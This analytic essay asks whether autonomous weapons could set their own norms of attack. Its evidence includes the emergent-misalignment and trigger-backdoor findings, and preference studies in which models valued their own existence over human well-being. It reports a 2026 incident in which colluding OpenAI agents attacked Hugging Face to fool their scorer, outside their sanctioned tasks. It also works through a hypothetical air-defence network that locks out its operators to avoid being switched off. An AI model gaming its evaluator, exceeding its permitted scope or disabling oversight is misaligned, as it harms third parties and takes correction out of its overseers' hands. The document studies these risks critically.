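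The agents enforced the useful rule and the pointless one in the same way, and nothing in their training would have stopped them from enforcing a harmful one. But Köster and colleagues decided which berries were taboo and rewarded agents for punishing offenders, so the experiment shows only that machines can learn to enforce a norm that humans wrote.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, had already left more for the agents to work out. Each agent could see every punishment in the group and had a component that used this information to learn which behaviour the group approved of. The designers also gave each agent a motive to punish whatever the group punished. Social norms emerged in groups containing these agents.

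Norms can also arise without punishment. In the simulations in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred rules from others' behavior and followed those rules. They converged on shared rules even when none existed at the start. The paper covers how agents learn what a norm requires, but not what would motivate them to follow it.

In both cases the designers gave the agents a general tendency to go along with the group, and at least some of the norms' content came from the group. Like a recruit who does whatever the platoon does, such an agent would pick up a rule in favour of shooting prisoners as readily as a rule against it, because it has no standard by which to reject either. This may not matter on the functional reading, since the effective rule would still have changed without a human decision, but it matters a great deal on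 the moral-agency reading.

### Preferences that nobody wrote

The rules in these experiments depend on a group, but a single language model might also contain something like values that its developers never specified. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such values by asking 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. The outcomes ranged from trivial ones, such as receiving a pet parrot, to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property.

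The researchers wanted to know whether a model's choices fitted together. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers, and assumed that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the model should choose each half the time. If x is ahead by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers then looked for the utilities that best fitted the actual choices. A good fit means that a single ranking explains most of what the model chose.

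They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z but z to x. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of options. The largest models did so in less than 1 per cent, and smaller models were less consistent. The researchers also report some disturbing rankings, including cases in which models valued their own existence above human well-being.

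One objection is that a model's answers can change with the wording of the question, so the ranking may partly reflect how the researchers asked. Mazeika and colleagues accept that framing affects answers, and they put each pair to the model in both orders and combined the results. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, each option gets 50 per cent, which the method treats as indifference. This prevents the order from creating a false preference, but it can also hide that the model's answer depended entirely on the order.

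The researchers found that larger models answered more consistently across variations of the same comparison, which partly answers the objection. But they mainly asked models which of two described states of the world they would prefer. A model might rank outcomes one way when it has to answer "A" or "B" and act quite differently when instructed to guard a convoy. People's stated preferences are also an imperfect guide to their actions.

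If the rankings are real, no human wrote them, and they should persist between uses because they come from the model's parameters. The experiment did not test whether a model would act on its ranking against orders. Humans could also see and alter the rankings. When the researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, its political bias decreased, even in scenarios the training had not covered.

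Consistency would not make these preferences moral norms. Someone can prefer parrots to goldfish and goldfish to snakes without thinking it is wrong to own a snake.

### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Developers often adapt a finished language model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Each example answer contained a security flaw and gave no warning of it.

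After this training, the model produced insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. Its behaviour also changed outside programming. Its answers to harmless questions sometimes included claims that AI should enslave humans, dangerous advice or praise for Nazi ideology. Another language model graded answers to a set of selected questions and rated 20 per cent of them "misaligned", meaning harmful in ways the model's developers did not intend. The figure was zero for the original model and about 50 per cent for the more recent GPT-4.1 after the same kind of training.

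Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a lesson on security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the change depends on the intention the examples imply. A model that learns to slip flaws into a stranger's program may also become more likely to produce other things a malicious person would write.

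Other teams have found the effect after training models from several developers on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow material. It is nearly absent in weaker models, however. Most of the training examples came at least partly from other language models, and when one team used incorrect answers written by people, the resulting misalignment came with general incoherence. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) call the effect broad "yet uneven" across questions. They used activity inside the model before fine-tuning to partly predict how well the fine-tuned model would do on different questions.

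An army that used a language model to plan missions could run into the same problem. Suppose its engineers fine-tuned the model on thousands of old plans in which officers had skipped the check for civilians to save time. The engineers would expect the model to skip that check too, but it might also start giving reckless advice about prisoners or the wounded. This is an inference from chat systems to military ones. None of these experiments tested a military planning system, and drones that only recognise vehicles do not use language models to do so.

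This result comes closer than the letter game to a change in a system's own rules. No human approved the broader behaviour, and it persists because it is in the model's parameters. But it is a poor candidate for a rule. Only one in five answers from the altered GPT-4o was misaligned, and Betley and colleagues describe the harmful ones as diffuse and not directed at any goal. The fine-tuned models also usually still refused openly harmful requests.

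Humans can reverse at least some of the change, since further training on a small number of harmless examples notably reduces it. Noticing the change may be harder, because the researchers also produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. Standard tests without that trigger would not have revealed the problem.

### The Hugging Face incident

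In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through a test of hacking skills. It meant to isolate them from one another, but some found a way to communicate. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

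Flaws in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. According to METR, they looked for a general way to fool the program that scored them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they thought the research would be widely useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

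A shared goal explains much of this. Agents with impossible tasks all needed a way past the same scorer, and each could gain from what the others discovered. But a shared goal does not fully explain why some agents risked ruining their own results to produce information for the rest. Other agents recruited them, sometimes with considerable pressure. One argued that the agent it was recruiting had nothing left to lose and asked it to honour its commitment.

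Imitation probably played a part as well. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and were still active, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Agents that arrived during the attack also joined very quickly. The agents were copies of a few models, so many of them would probably respond alike to the same messages, much as groups of identical agents settle on the same letter. Nearly unanimous participation is therefore weak evidence that each agent had considered the matter and agreed.

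The agents also developed what METR calls "coordination norms", with labels such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, to avoid interfering with one another's work on shared systems. These look like conventions like those in the drone example, since each agent benefited from following them if the others did. Even so, coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

The inclination to help peers is the best candidate for a social norm in the fuller sense. It may have been an expectation that agents picked up on the board, or a disposition they already had from training. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so its findings cannot show which. A shared goal seems to best explain the attack as a whole, with conventions that helped the agents pursue it and imitation that drew in more of them.

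METR's account of the agents' motives also has weaknesses. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. They could not question the main model. They inferred motives largely from the reasoning the agents wrote down, which may not fully record what drove their behaviour. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR states that the text notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

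The incident comes closer than any of the experiments to meeting the conditions for machines having their own norms. No human wrote or approved the agents' arrangements, and the agents followed them even where doing so conflicted with the limits of their tasks. In effect, the agents attacked a target that nobody had permitted. It is less clear whether they had a lasting rule about whom they could attack. Agents passed their practices on to new agents for several days, and OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned boards in training since May, but METR did not investigate those earlier cases. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and investigators could later read most of what the agents had written. Humans could therefore see and stop the attack, though not before it had done harm.

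If the agents' written reasoning is sincere, it is evidence against a moral norm. They could call the attack unethical and still take part, so they did not treat that judgement as binding. People do this too, but the same judgement usually holds them back on other occasions. A soldier who joins a killing he believes is wrong may refuse the next time, or report his comrades afterwards.

### What evidence of a moral norm would look like

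Researchers could adapt the letter game to look for a moral norm. Ashery and colleagues suggest replacing the letters with more sensitive human norms. In a military version, simulated drones could choose whether to fire on soldiers who surrender. Once a group had settled on sparing them, the researchers would award more points for firing, add stubborn agents that always fired, and remove any penalty. They would then check whether any agent still spared surrendering soldiers.

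*Benchmarking large language model agent societies* makes this kind of change to another game. It compares how often agents betray a partner under the usual rules and in a variant where cooperating always has the higher payoff. An agent that still betrays its partner in the variant is not simply responding to the incentives, and may be repeating a pattern from its training.

Training would complicate the drone experiment too, because language models learn from human writing that condemns killing prisoners. A drone that spared prisoners might be applying a human norm. On the moral-agency reading, researchers would need to see the drone extend or reject a rule for a reason before they could say it had a norm of its own. None of the experiments with letters, berries, preferences or insecure code tested for this, and METR found no such norm behind the Hugging Face attack.

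None of this work involved a weapon in service. To show that such a weapon's norms had changed, investigators would need records of what it attacked before and after the change, and of the orders in force at the time.

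## Arguments that weapons with their own norms are a remote prospect

Nobody has publicly documented a weapon in service that changed its own norms, and many writers call the prospect remote. They may be making any of three different claims: that it is far off in time, that it is improbable, or that it does not deserve attention now. An event can be distant but almost certain, like the return of Halley's Comet in 2061, or improbable but possible tonight, like an accidental nuclear launch. Whether a danger deserves attention also depends on how bad it would be and what precautions cost, which is why people insure their houses against fire even though a fire in any one house this year is improbable.

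Showing that a weapon is unlikely to develop its own norms this year does not show that none ever will. Something with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has a 26 per cent chance of happening within thirty years.

Six arguments concern when weapons might set their own norms and how likely this is. Several are much stronger if setting norms means holding and revising them for reasons (the moral-agency reading) than if it means only that a weapon's effective rules of attack change without human approval (the functional reading).

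### No existing weapon chooses its own classes of target

The simplest argument starts from the weapons that armies have now:

1. A weapon with its own norms would decide for itself what classes of object to attack.
2. No existing weapon does this.
3. A capability that no existing weapon has will take a long time to develop.
4. Weapons with their own norms are therefore far off in time.

The second premise comes from a 2021 textbook that Bartneck and colleagues wrote in February 2019, four years before OpenAI released GPT-4. The public evidence still supports the premise for weapons that attack tanks or radars. The premise is harder to apply to a classifier that has learned from examples what a "threat" is, since people may never have decided what the word covers.

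The third premise is the weak one, and Bartneck and colleagues do not assert it. A capability can be missing because nobody knows how to build it or because nobody wants it. No company sells a car that chooses its own destination, but an engineer could make one by connecting the navigation system to a random number generator. A programmer could likewise connect a language model to a drone's target list and let the model add entries. This would be a terrible weapon, but building it would not require a scientific breakthrough.

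A defender of the argument can reply that the lack of demand is itself good evidence. Armies have used autonomous weapons since the American Civil War and have always chosen the target classes themselves. That is a reason to think weapons with their own norms are improbable, but it does not show that they are far off, because armies could change their minds faster than scientists could solve a hard problem. The third premise is more convincing on the moral-agency reading, since nobody knows how to build a machine that holds norms for reasons.

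### Humans decide and machines execute

In 2018, Welsh argued in Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* that machines do not really make decisions. He was answering critics who find it obscene for a "soulless" machine to decide to kill someone, and he was not discussing how remote Skynet is. But if his argument works, it also rules out a weapon that sets its own norms:

1. When a machine follows a rule that a person put into it, the person made the decision and the machine only executes it.
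2. Someone who trains a machine on examples puts rules into it, just as a programmer does.
3. People program or train every weapon.
4. No weapon therefore makes its own decisions about whom to attack.

Suppose a programmer gives a robot a rule to shoot any human who wears an enemy uniform and carries a weapon. When the robot's sensors detect such a person, it shoots. Welsh thinks the programmer, who deliberated, made the decision when installing the rule, much as someone who sets a recorder in the morning decides then to record the evening's programme. The robot had no doubts and felt no guilt.

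Welsh extends this to machine learning by holding trainers morally responsible for what their systems do, especially if they cannot explain it. He writes that such ignorance "would make them reckless and negligent."

This concession undermines his second premise. A driver who never checks the brakes and hits a cyclist is guilty of negligence, and not something worse, because the driver did not decide to hit anyone. If the engineers who retrained a classifier had decided that it should attack ambulances, they would be guilty of something much worse than negligence. Anyone who calls them negligent therefore accepts that they did not choose the rule, and the functional reading requires only that nobody chose it.

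Welsh could answer that if no human wrote a rule, the machine did not write it either. When a landslide buries a village, neither a person nor the landslide has decided that it should. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to describe every unexpected attack as the weapon's decision.

However, this argument does not show that weapons with their own norms are remote. If being trained by someone else meant that an agent could never decide anything, children would never make their own decisions, because parents and teachers train them. Welsh needs a further reason to think that machines will never deliberate as grown children do. His observation that a robot follows its rule without doubt or conscience describes present machines and does not show how long this will remain true.

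### Moral agency and badly specified objectives

Reitinger gives a different reason for setting aside weapons with "a loop of their own", as he might call them:

1. A weapon has a loop of its own only if it has something akin to moral agency.
2. No existing machine has this, and even artificial general intelligence might not.
3. Such weapons therefore do not exist, and questions about their responsibility are unnecessary for now.

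He suspects that some of the confusion about loops comes from people overestimating today's technology. In his view, all of today's weapons are tools that operators wield. A person still gives the order, though they may now do so by switching on a device instead of pulling a trigger.

Reitinger's argument is sound as a description of existing weapons if one accepts his definition, but it is less useful for predicting when weapons might set their own norms. He points out that companies improving driverless cars and other consumer products also advance military technology, since both rely on computer vision, and that a technology may look very different in five years. Better computer vision does not amount to moral agency, but such rapid change makes any long-term forecast doubtful.

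A bigger problem is that a machine can be dangerous in the way people fear from Skynet without any moral agency. The AI researcher Stuart Russell made this point in 2014. According to AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, his main concern about advanced AI is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions, meaning those with the highest expected score under a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Russell warns that this function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources.

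Suppose designers tell an air-defence network to minimise the number of missiles that hit a base. The network predicts that two missiles will get through if it waits to shoot them down, but an average of 0.5 will if it destroys the launchers first. The launchers are in a neutral country, but the designers never mentioned neutral countries, so the network prepares to attack the launchers.

The network also predicts a 10 per cent chance that its operators will see where it is aiming and switch it off, in which case ten missiles will hit the base. The expected number of hits is then

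0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45

If the network locks the operators out first, the expected number falls back to 0.5, so it locks them out. It does this without any desire to survive or any view about neutral countries. On the functional reading, its effective rules of attack have changed, because they now include a class of target that no human approved and the operators can no longer remove. On the moral-agency reading, the network has only carried out a calculation.

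The designers could add rules against attacking neutral countries and locking people out. This would help, but they would have to think of every such rule, which is the difficulty Russell describes. A better defence of Reitinger's position is that most weapons are nowhere near capable enough to cause this problem. The network in the example has to predict what its operators will do and have some means of stopping them. A Phalanx gun also has an imperfectly specified objective, and will fire at a friendly aircraft that matches its criteria, but it cannot plan to keep its power on. Russell's argument shows that the danger does not require moral agency, but how soon it might arise depends on how quickly weapons, or the systems that direct them, acquire a general ability to plan.

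### Following rules and making them

Another argument relies on the difficulty that machines have with laws:

1. Machines struggle to follow abstract rules such as the laws of war.
2. An agent that struggles to follow abstract rules is far from being able to make them.
3. Machines are therefore far from making their own rules of attack.

Schieman (2024), of the US Military Academy, argues in detail for the first premise in *LAWS and the Law*, although he does not draw the conclusion. He thinks people underestimate how hard it is to follow a law because they do it so easily themselves.

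One difficulty is that rules vary in how much they leave to interpretation. A computer command leaves nothing, while "treat people with respect" leaves nearly everything. Laws fall in between, and the laws of war include both precise and open-ended rules.

Laws are also hard for machines to apply because their wording can be vague. A treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions requires armed forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid killing civilians. This rule could be very strict or hardly restrict anyone, depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. A machine cannot apply the rule until it knows how people in the relevant community use the word.

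Laws also depend on one another. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally taken this to prohibit assassination, though few readers would guess that from the text. The first Geneva Convention protects medical vehicles that display a red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be carrying the wounded, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons. Anyone applying these rules has to weigh the purpose of protecting the wounded against the military reason for the exception.

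Welsh is more optimistic in his Quillette article. He suggests that a machine could handle much of proportionality with a look-up table that matches each target to a weapon, such as an anti-tank missile for a tank and a bullet for an infantryman. He considers a tank beside a kindergarten a harder case, but not an impossible one. But the rule of proportionality exists for just such cases, and a table of targets and weapons would not help with them, so Schieman's account of the difficulty is more convincing.

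But his evidence does not support the second premise, because making a rule is often easier than following one. A child who cannot follow the rules of chess can still invent a game with the pieces. In experiments, simulated agents far simpler than a modern language model have settled on conventions that nobody chose. Similarly, a weapon could start treating ambulances as targets without understanding the Geneva Conventions.

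On the functional reading, difficulty with abstract rules may even make the scenario more likely. Suppose a machine learns too lax a meaning of "reasonable" and, on every mission, takes fewer precautions than the law requires. If nobody notices, its own rule has replaced the one people intended it to follow. A machine that understood the law better would be less likely to make this mistake.

The argument is stronger on the moral-agency reading, because an agent that revises a norm for reasons has to understand it. Schieman draws on the philosopher Paul Boghossian, who holds that people follow a rule only if they accept it and their acceptance explains what they do. Schieman imagines a rule that requires shoes at the computer. He is wearing shoes as he types, so he complies with the rule, but he is not following it. A machine trained on examples of lawful attacks might comply with the ban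 on targeting civilians in the same accidental way. It might also have learned a slightly different rule, such as a ban that holds only when other things are equal.

### What rapid progress changes

When ChatGPT was new, Schieman doubted that systems trained on large amounts of data could handle cases unlike the ones they had learned from, but he acknowledged that this might change sooner than anyone could reasonably expect.

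METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, also measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. A system's "50 per cent time horizon" is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at at least 16 hours.

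The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about 274-fold, or roughly eight doublings in three years. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The latest figure is evidence that the model can do long tasks, but it is too imprecise to be a good basis for extending the trend.

These results are only indirect evidence about weapons. The tasks mostly involve software, where success is fairly easy to judge. A weapon that worked half the time would be useless or worse. The models also need far more computing power than a small drone can carry. Most importantly, the horizon measures what a system can do, not what it treats as right or wrong, so a longer horizon does not obviously bring a machine closer to having moral norms.

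However, planning over many hours is the sort of ability the air-defence network needed to lock out its operators, so progress of this kind makes Russell's argument more pressing. It also weakens any forecast that relies on what machines could not do a few years ago. Welsh was writing about the machines of 2018, and Bartneck and colleagues about those of 2019.

Newer models partly weaken Schieman's first premise by making it less plausible that machines cannot grasp abstract rules. They can explain what "reasonable precautions" might require in a situation that nobody has described to them, which suggests that they represent abstract rules in some form. But there is also new evidence that grasping a rule does not guarantee following it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, and still took part. On Boghossian's account, they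 were not following the rule they could state, because it did not govern what they did.

### Autonomy within limits

Impressive results in tests have misled forecasters before. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, compares predictions about killer robots with predictions about driverless cars. In 2015, Elon Musk predicted complete autonomy by 2017, and in 2017 General Motors promised to mass-produce fully autonomous vehicles in 2019. Investors spent more than $100 billion on the technology from 2010, but by the end of 2022 Uber, Lyft, Volkswagen and Ford had given up their own projects. The cars worked well on sunny roads in California and Arizona but badly when something unusual happened. Schraagen expects war to be harder, because a drone that works in peacetime tests may not cope with wartime conditions. He thinks the technology people fear may never arrive.

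His evidence about cars ends in 2023. Schieman thought in 2024 that driverless cars were making measurable progress, and Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. The forecasters were wrong about the date by many years but right that the technology would work. The comparison is therefore a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when a technology will arrive, but a weaker reason to think it never will.

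Schraagen's main argument does not depend on cars:

1. A weapon sets its own norms only if it governs itself, which includes choosing its own goals.
2. Every weapon gets its goals and limits from people.
3. No weapon therefore sets its own norms, and none will as long as people keep designing weapons this way.

Schraagen calls this "bounded autonomy", after the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, in which people choose sensibly but only within a simplified picture of the world. He takes his standard of full autonomy from Kaber, who proposed in 2018 that an autonomous agent must be able to keep working in its environment, act without help from others, and govern itself. A gun like Phalanx can keep working at sea and fire without help, but it does not govern itself, because people set the limits on the speed and angle of the objects it attacks.

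Schraagen also distinguishes "platform autonomy", a weapon's ability to select and engage targets, from "mission autonomy", which covers what the weapon should do and under what constraints. He reserves mission autonomy for humans. Hundreds of people may work for months on the targeting process before a weapon takes off, so anyone who looks only at the weapon in flight will miss most of the human control over it.

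In the Future of Life Institute's *Problem defining autonomous weapons*, the political scientist Heather Roff refers to what the UK Ministry of Defence calls the Empty Hangar Problem. Nobody expects to walk into a hangar and find that an autonomous plane has decided on its own to go to war. Roff says this is "just not going to happen", because people will always decide to use such systems themselves.

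She is very probably right that weapons will not leave the hangar on their own. But a commander sent the drones that attack ambulances after retraining, and the change was in what they attacked. People can therefore decide to use a weapon without settling what its rules will be a year later.

The second premise also treats the limits people intend as if they were the limits that take effect. OpenAI set limits on the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, but the limits did not hold. Even a system that keeps its assigned goal can act outside human policy. Kaber accepts that AI can form subgoals, though not a top-level goal. The air-defence network kept its goal of protecting the base, but its subgoal of attacking the neutral country added a class of targets that nobody had approved.

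Schraagen has a good reply for many weapons, because some limits do not depend on what a machine has learned. A missile with twenty minutes of fuel cannot follow a rule of its own for long, and people can change the software before they launch the next one. The reply is weaker for a planning system that runs for months and chooses targets for many weapons, because fuel does not limit how long it runs. Schraagen does not rule out that weapons able to learn without human intervention will one day exist, but he expects that responsible commanders would refuse to use them.

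Losing contact with a weapon makes its limits harder to enforce. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* discusses Taranis, a remotely piloted experimental British stealth aircraft. If its satellite link failed in combat, the aircraft might wait for the signal to return or fly home, but it was unclear what it would do if attacked. An army that expects to lose contact has to write instructions for such events in advance. Covering more events requires more general instructions, which the machine has to interpret more.

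A missile that loses its signal still has the rules it was launched with, so a broken link does not by itself give a weapon new norms. But if the rules have already changed, or change during the mission, nobody can see this or intervene until contact returns. That may take hours for an aircraft and might take months for an underwater drone.

### What commanders will accept

The strongest reason to think such weapons improbable concerns the people who would have to use them:

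1. Commanders want weapons that are predictable and follow orders.
2. A weapon that rewrote its orders would do neither.
3. Armies do not field weapons that their commanders reject.
4. Armies will therefore not field weapons with their own norms.

Schraagen expects commanders to distrust a weapon that learns without human intervention, because it would be practically unpredictable and nobody could guarantee that it would follow the rules of engagement. Buyers seem to want obedience from general-purpose AI too. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the US military asked for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", as a freedom-of-information lawsuit revealed. A buyer who dislikes software that refuses requests would presumably dislike a weapon that chose its own enemies even more.

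This argument applies on both readings, and progress in AI cannot refute it because it does not depend on any technology being difficult. But commanders can reject only what they know about, so although none would order a drone with a faulty estimate of civilian harm, an army might buy one and use it for years because its settings looked correct. The argument makes it improbable that an army will deliberately acquire a weapon that sets its own norms, but it does not settle whether an army will acquire one by accident.

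Armies may also accept some unpredictability if they fear losing to a faster enemy. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes US general Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who told the Senate in 2020 that the military should move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop to decide "at the speed of relevance". In 2024, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Craig Martell, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. Welsh argues in his Quillette article that future wars will increasingly be too fast for human brains, and that countries relying on human brains risk losing.

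These remarks mostly concern the decision to fire rather than the rules a weapon applies. But American policy in 2026 also favours developing and updating AI quickly, which is relevant to those rules. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a memo in which Pete Hegseth, head of what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tells commanders to "weaponise learning speed" and to measure how long each cycle takes. He adds that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Department of War (2026) required its main AI projects to demonstrate progress every month, with a first demonstration by users within six months.

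Hegseth has also said that the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Some of these barriers may well be pointless paperwork, but testing is how an army would discover that an update had made a classifier mark ambulances as military vehicles. Commanders who want predictable weapons need this testing, even though their superiors want to speed it up.

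A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an army retrains a targeting model every night, and each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a lasting change in targets that nobody approves and the tests miss. If the updates are independent, the chance of at least one such change in a year is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31 per cent

For an army with ten such models, the yearly chance is about 97 per cent. If better testing reduces the chance per update to 1 in 100,000, the yearly figures fall to about 0.4 per cent for one model and 4 per cent for ten. Nobody knows the true rate, and updates to the same model would not be independent. The commanders in both cases want equally predictable weapons, but the risk depends on how often the army updates its models and how well it tests them.

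### General-purpose models in military work

A drone's recognition model can mislabel an object but cannot write a policy, whereas a language model can propose a new class of targets and give reasons for attacking it. Using language models in military planning therefore brings AI closer to the stage at which people make the rules.

Such use is now widespread in the United States. AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX on classified networks. According to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, troops use AI for planning, logistics and targeting, and more than 1.3 million people used the Pentagon's main AI platform in its first five months. Newer suppliers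 said the military now takes less than three months to bring their products onto classified networks, down from 18 months or longer.

Anthropic was the missing company. The military had already used Anthropic's Claude models during the Iran conflict and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Anthropic wanted the contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to monitor Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

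By September, the Pentagon had begun to deploy "military-tuned" models and expected to finish moving all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, a bipartisan group of former officials asked a federal appeals court to reconsider its decision in the Anthropic-Pentagon dispute, saying the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The case matters here because a supplier's contract is one of the few outside limits on whether an army may put a general-purpose model in charge of a weapon.

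An anonymous source told AP that one company's contract calls for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. TechSpot reports that several of the companies have said their technology will not be used for autonomous weapons. No public evidence shows that any of these models decides which classes of target to attack without human approval.

The scenario no longer requires a new invention, because a machine that can propose targeting rules already exists and troops have access to it. Tuning it for military work could change its behaviour more widely than its engineers expect, as happened when researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code. Human approval is the main thing that keeps it out of the policy loop, and approval works only if people have the time and confidence to refuse. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, told AP that the military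 still has to work out how to introduce such tools quickly while training operators not to trust them too much.

### The two readings compared

The table sets out how the arguments bear on time and probability.

| | Is it far off in time? | Is it improbable? |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral-agency reading** | Probably, though nobody can give a date. Reitinger is right that no known machine is a moral agent, and Schieman shows how much understanding the laws of war require. Rapid progress weakens Schieman's point more than Reitinger's. | Probably. Commanders would reject a weapon that could decide its orders were wrong. Welsh's argument about installation adds support only if machines will never deliberate. |
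| **Functional reading** | No. Bartneck and colleagues found no weapon that defines its own targets, but engineers could build one with existing methods. Russell's argument shows that it would not need moral agency. | Unsettled. Commanders' preferences make a deliberate purchase improbable, and the limits Schraagen describes make a lasting change improbable in a single-use weapon. An accidental change is more likely where armies retrain models often, test them hurriedly or rely on general-purpose models to plan attacks. |

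## How autonomous weapons change human norms of force

A weapon can work exactly as its designers intended and still change an army's ideas about whom its soldiers may attack and how carefully they must check first. Bode and Huelss (2018) argue in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that how states develop, test and use autonomous weapons changes what people regard as appropriate force, without a treaty and often without public discussion.

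A "norm" here means a standard of appropriateness that a group of people or states shares. The weapon itself holds no such standard, but it can change the one people hold, just as a speed camera that records only drivers at least 10 per cent over the limit can change what drivers regard as a reasonable speed.

Bode and Huelss distinguish fundamental norms about what is morally right, such as human rights, from procedural norms about what works in a particular organisation, such as efficiency and obedience to orders. Scholars of international relations have mostly studied how fundamental norms emerge from campaigns, public argument and negotiation. Bode and Huelss think procedural norms can also determine what a fundamental norm means in practice, or even displace it. For example, every state might agree that humans must control the use of force, but the routine at an operator's console could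 determine how much control is enough.

### How a default becomes a standard

Targeting software might treat anyone within 50 metres of a rocket launcher as part of its crew because the engineer who wrote the software needed some figure for the first version and chose 50.

Officers can change the 50-metre figure, but they leave it alone because they would have to justify a different one to their superiors. They also stop asking analysts to find out what each person near a launcher is doing, and the analysts move to other work. After a few years, instructors teach recruits the 50-metre rule as the normal way to do the job.

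Then an attack kills a farmer 40 metres from a launcher. Investigators find that the soldiers followed procedure and close the case. The law of war still protects farmers, but the army has judged its soldiers by the engineer's provisional figure.

Huelss (2019), in *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force*, distinguishes what is normal, meaning what most people do, from norms about what they ought to do. An army could therefore have a habit of using force in a certain way without believing that it ought to. Huelss argues that a normal way of using force can become a norm once it is widespread. Competition may speed this up. Bode and Huelss expect armies to feel pressure to copy a new practice that gives another army an advantage.

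The process can also fail at any step. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had not adapted to trusting his computer system, and he dismissed its warning of a nuclear attack as a false alarm. Bode and Huelss also accept that some military norms discourage autonomy, because armies are organised around control. The US military has cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them, and one analyst found a "cultural disinclination" to leave attack decisions to software.

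### Air defence and the Patriot crew

Air defence has the longest record of people working with automated weapons. At least 89 militaries use such systems. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 of these systems and looked closely at four that had shot down the wrong aircraft. Those aircraft included three airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

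As designers gave more tasks to the machines, operators changed from active controllers into passive supervisors. An operator may have nothing useful to do for long periods, and then only seconds to judge whether the computer has identified an aircraft correctly. The operator would then know less about the situation than someone who had been tracking the aircraft. Bode and Watts describe the operators' remaining role as "minimal but impossibly complex". They argue that for real control, operators need to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, know what is happening around them, and be able to question the system instead of simply trusting it.

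This is good evidence that design choices changed what operators do, but it is harder to show that the new routine became a standard for judging operators.

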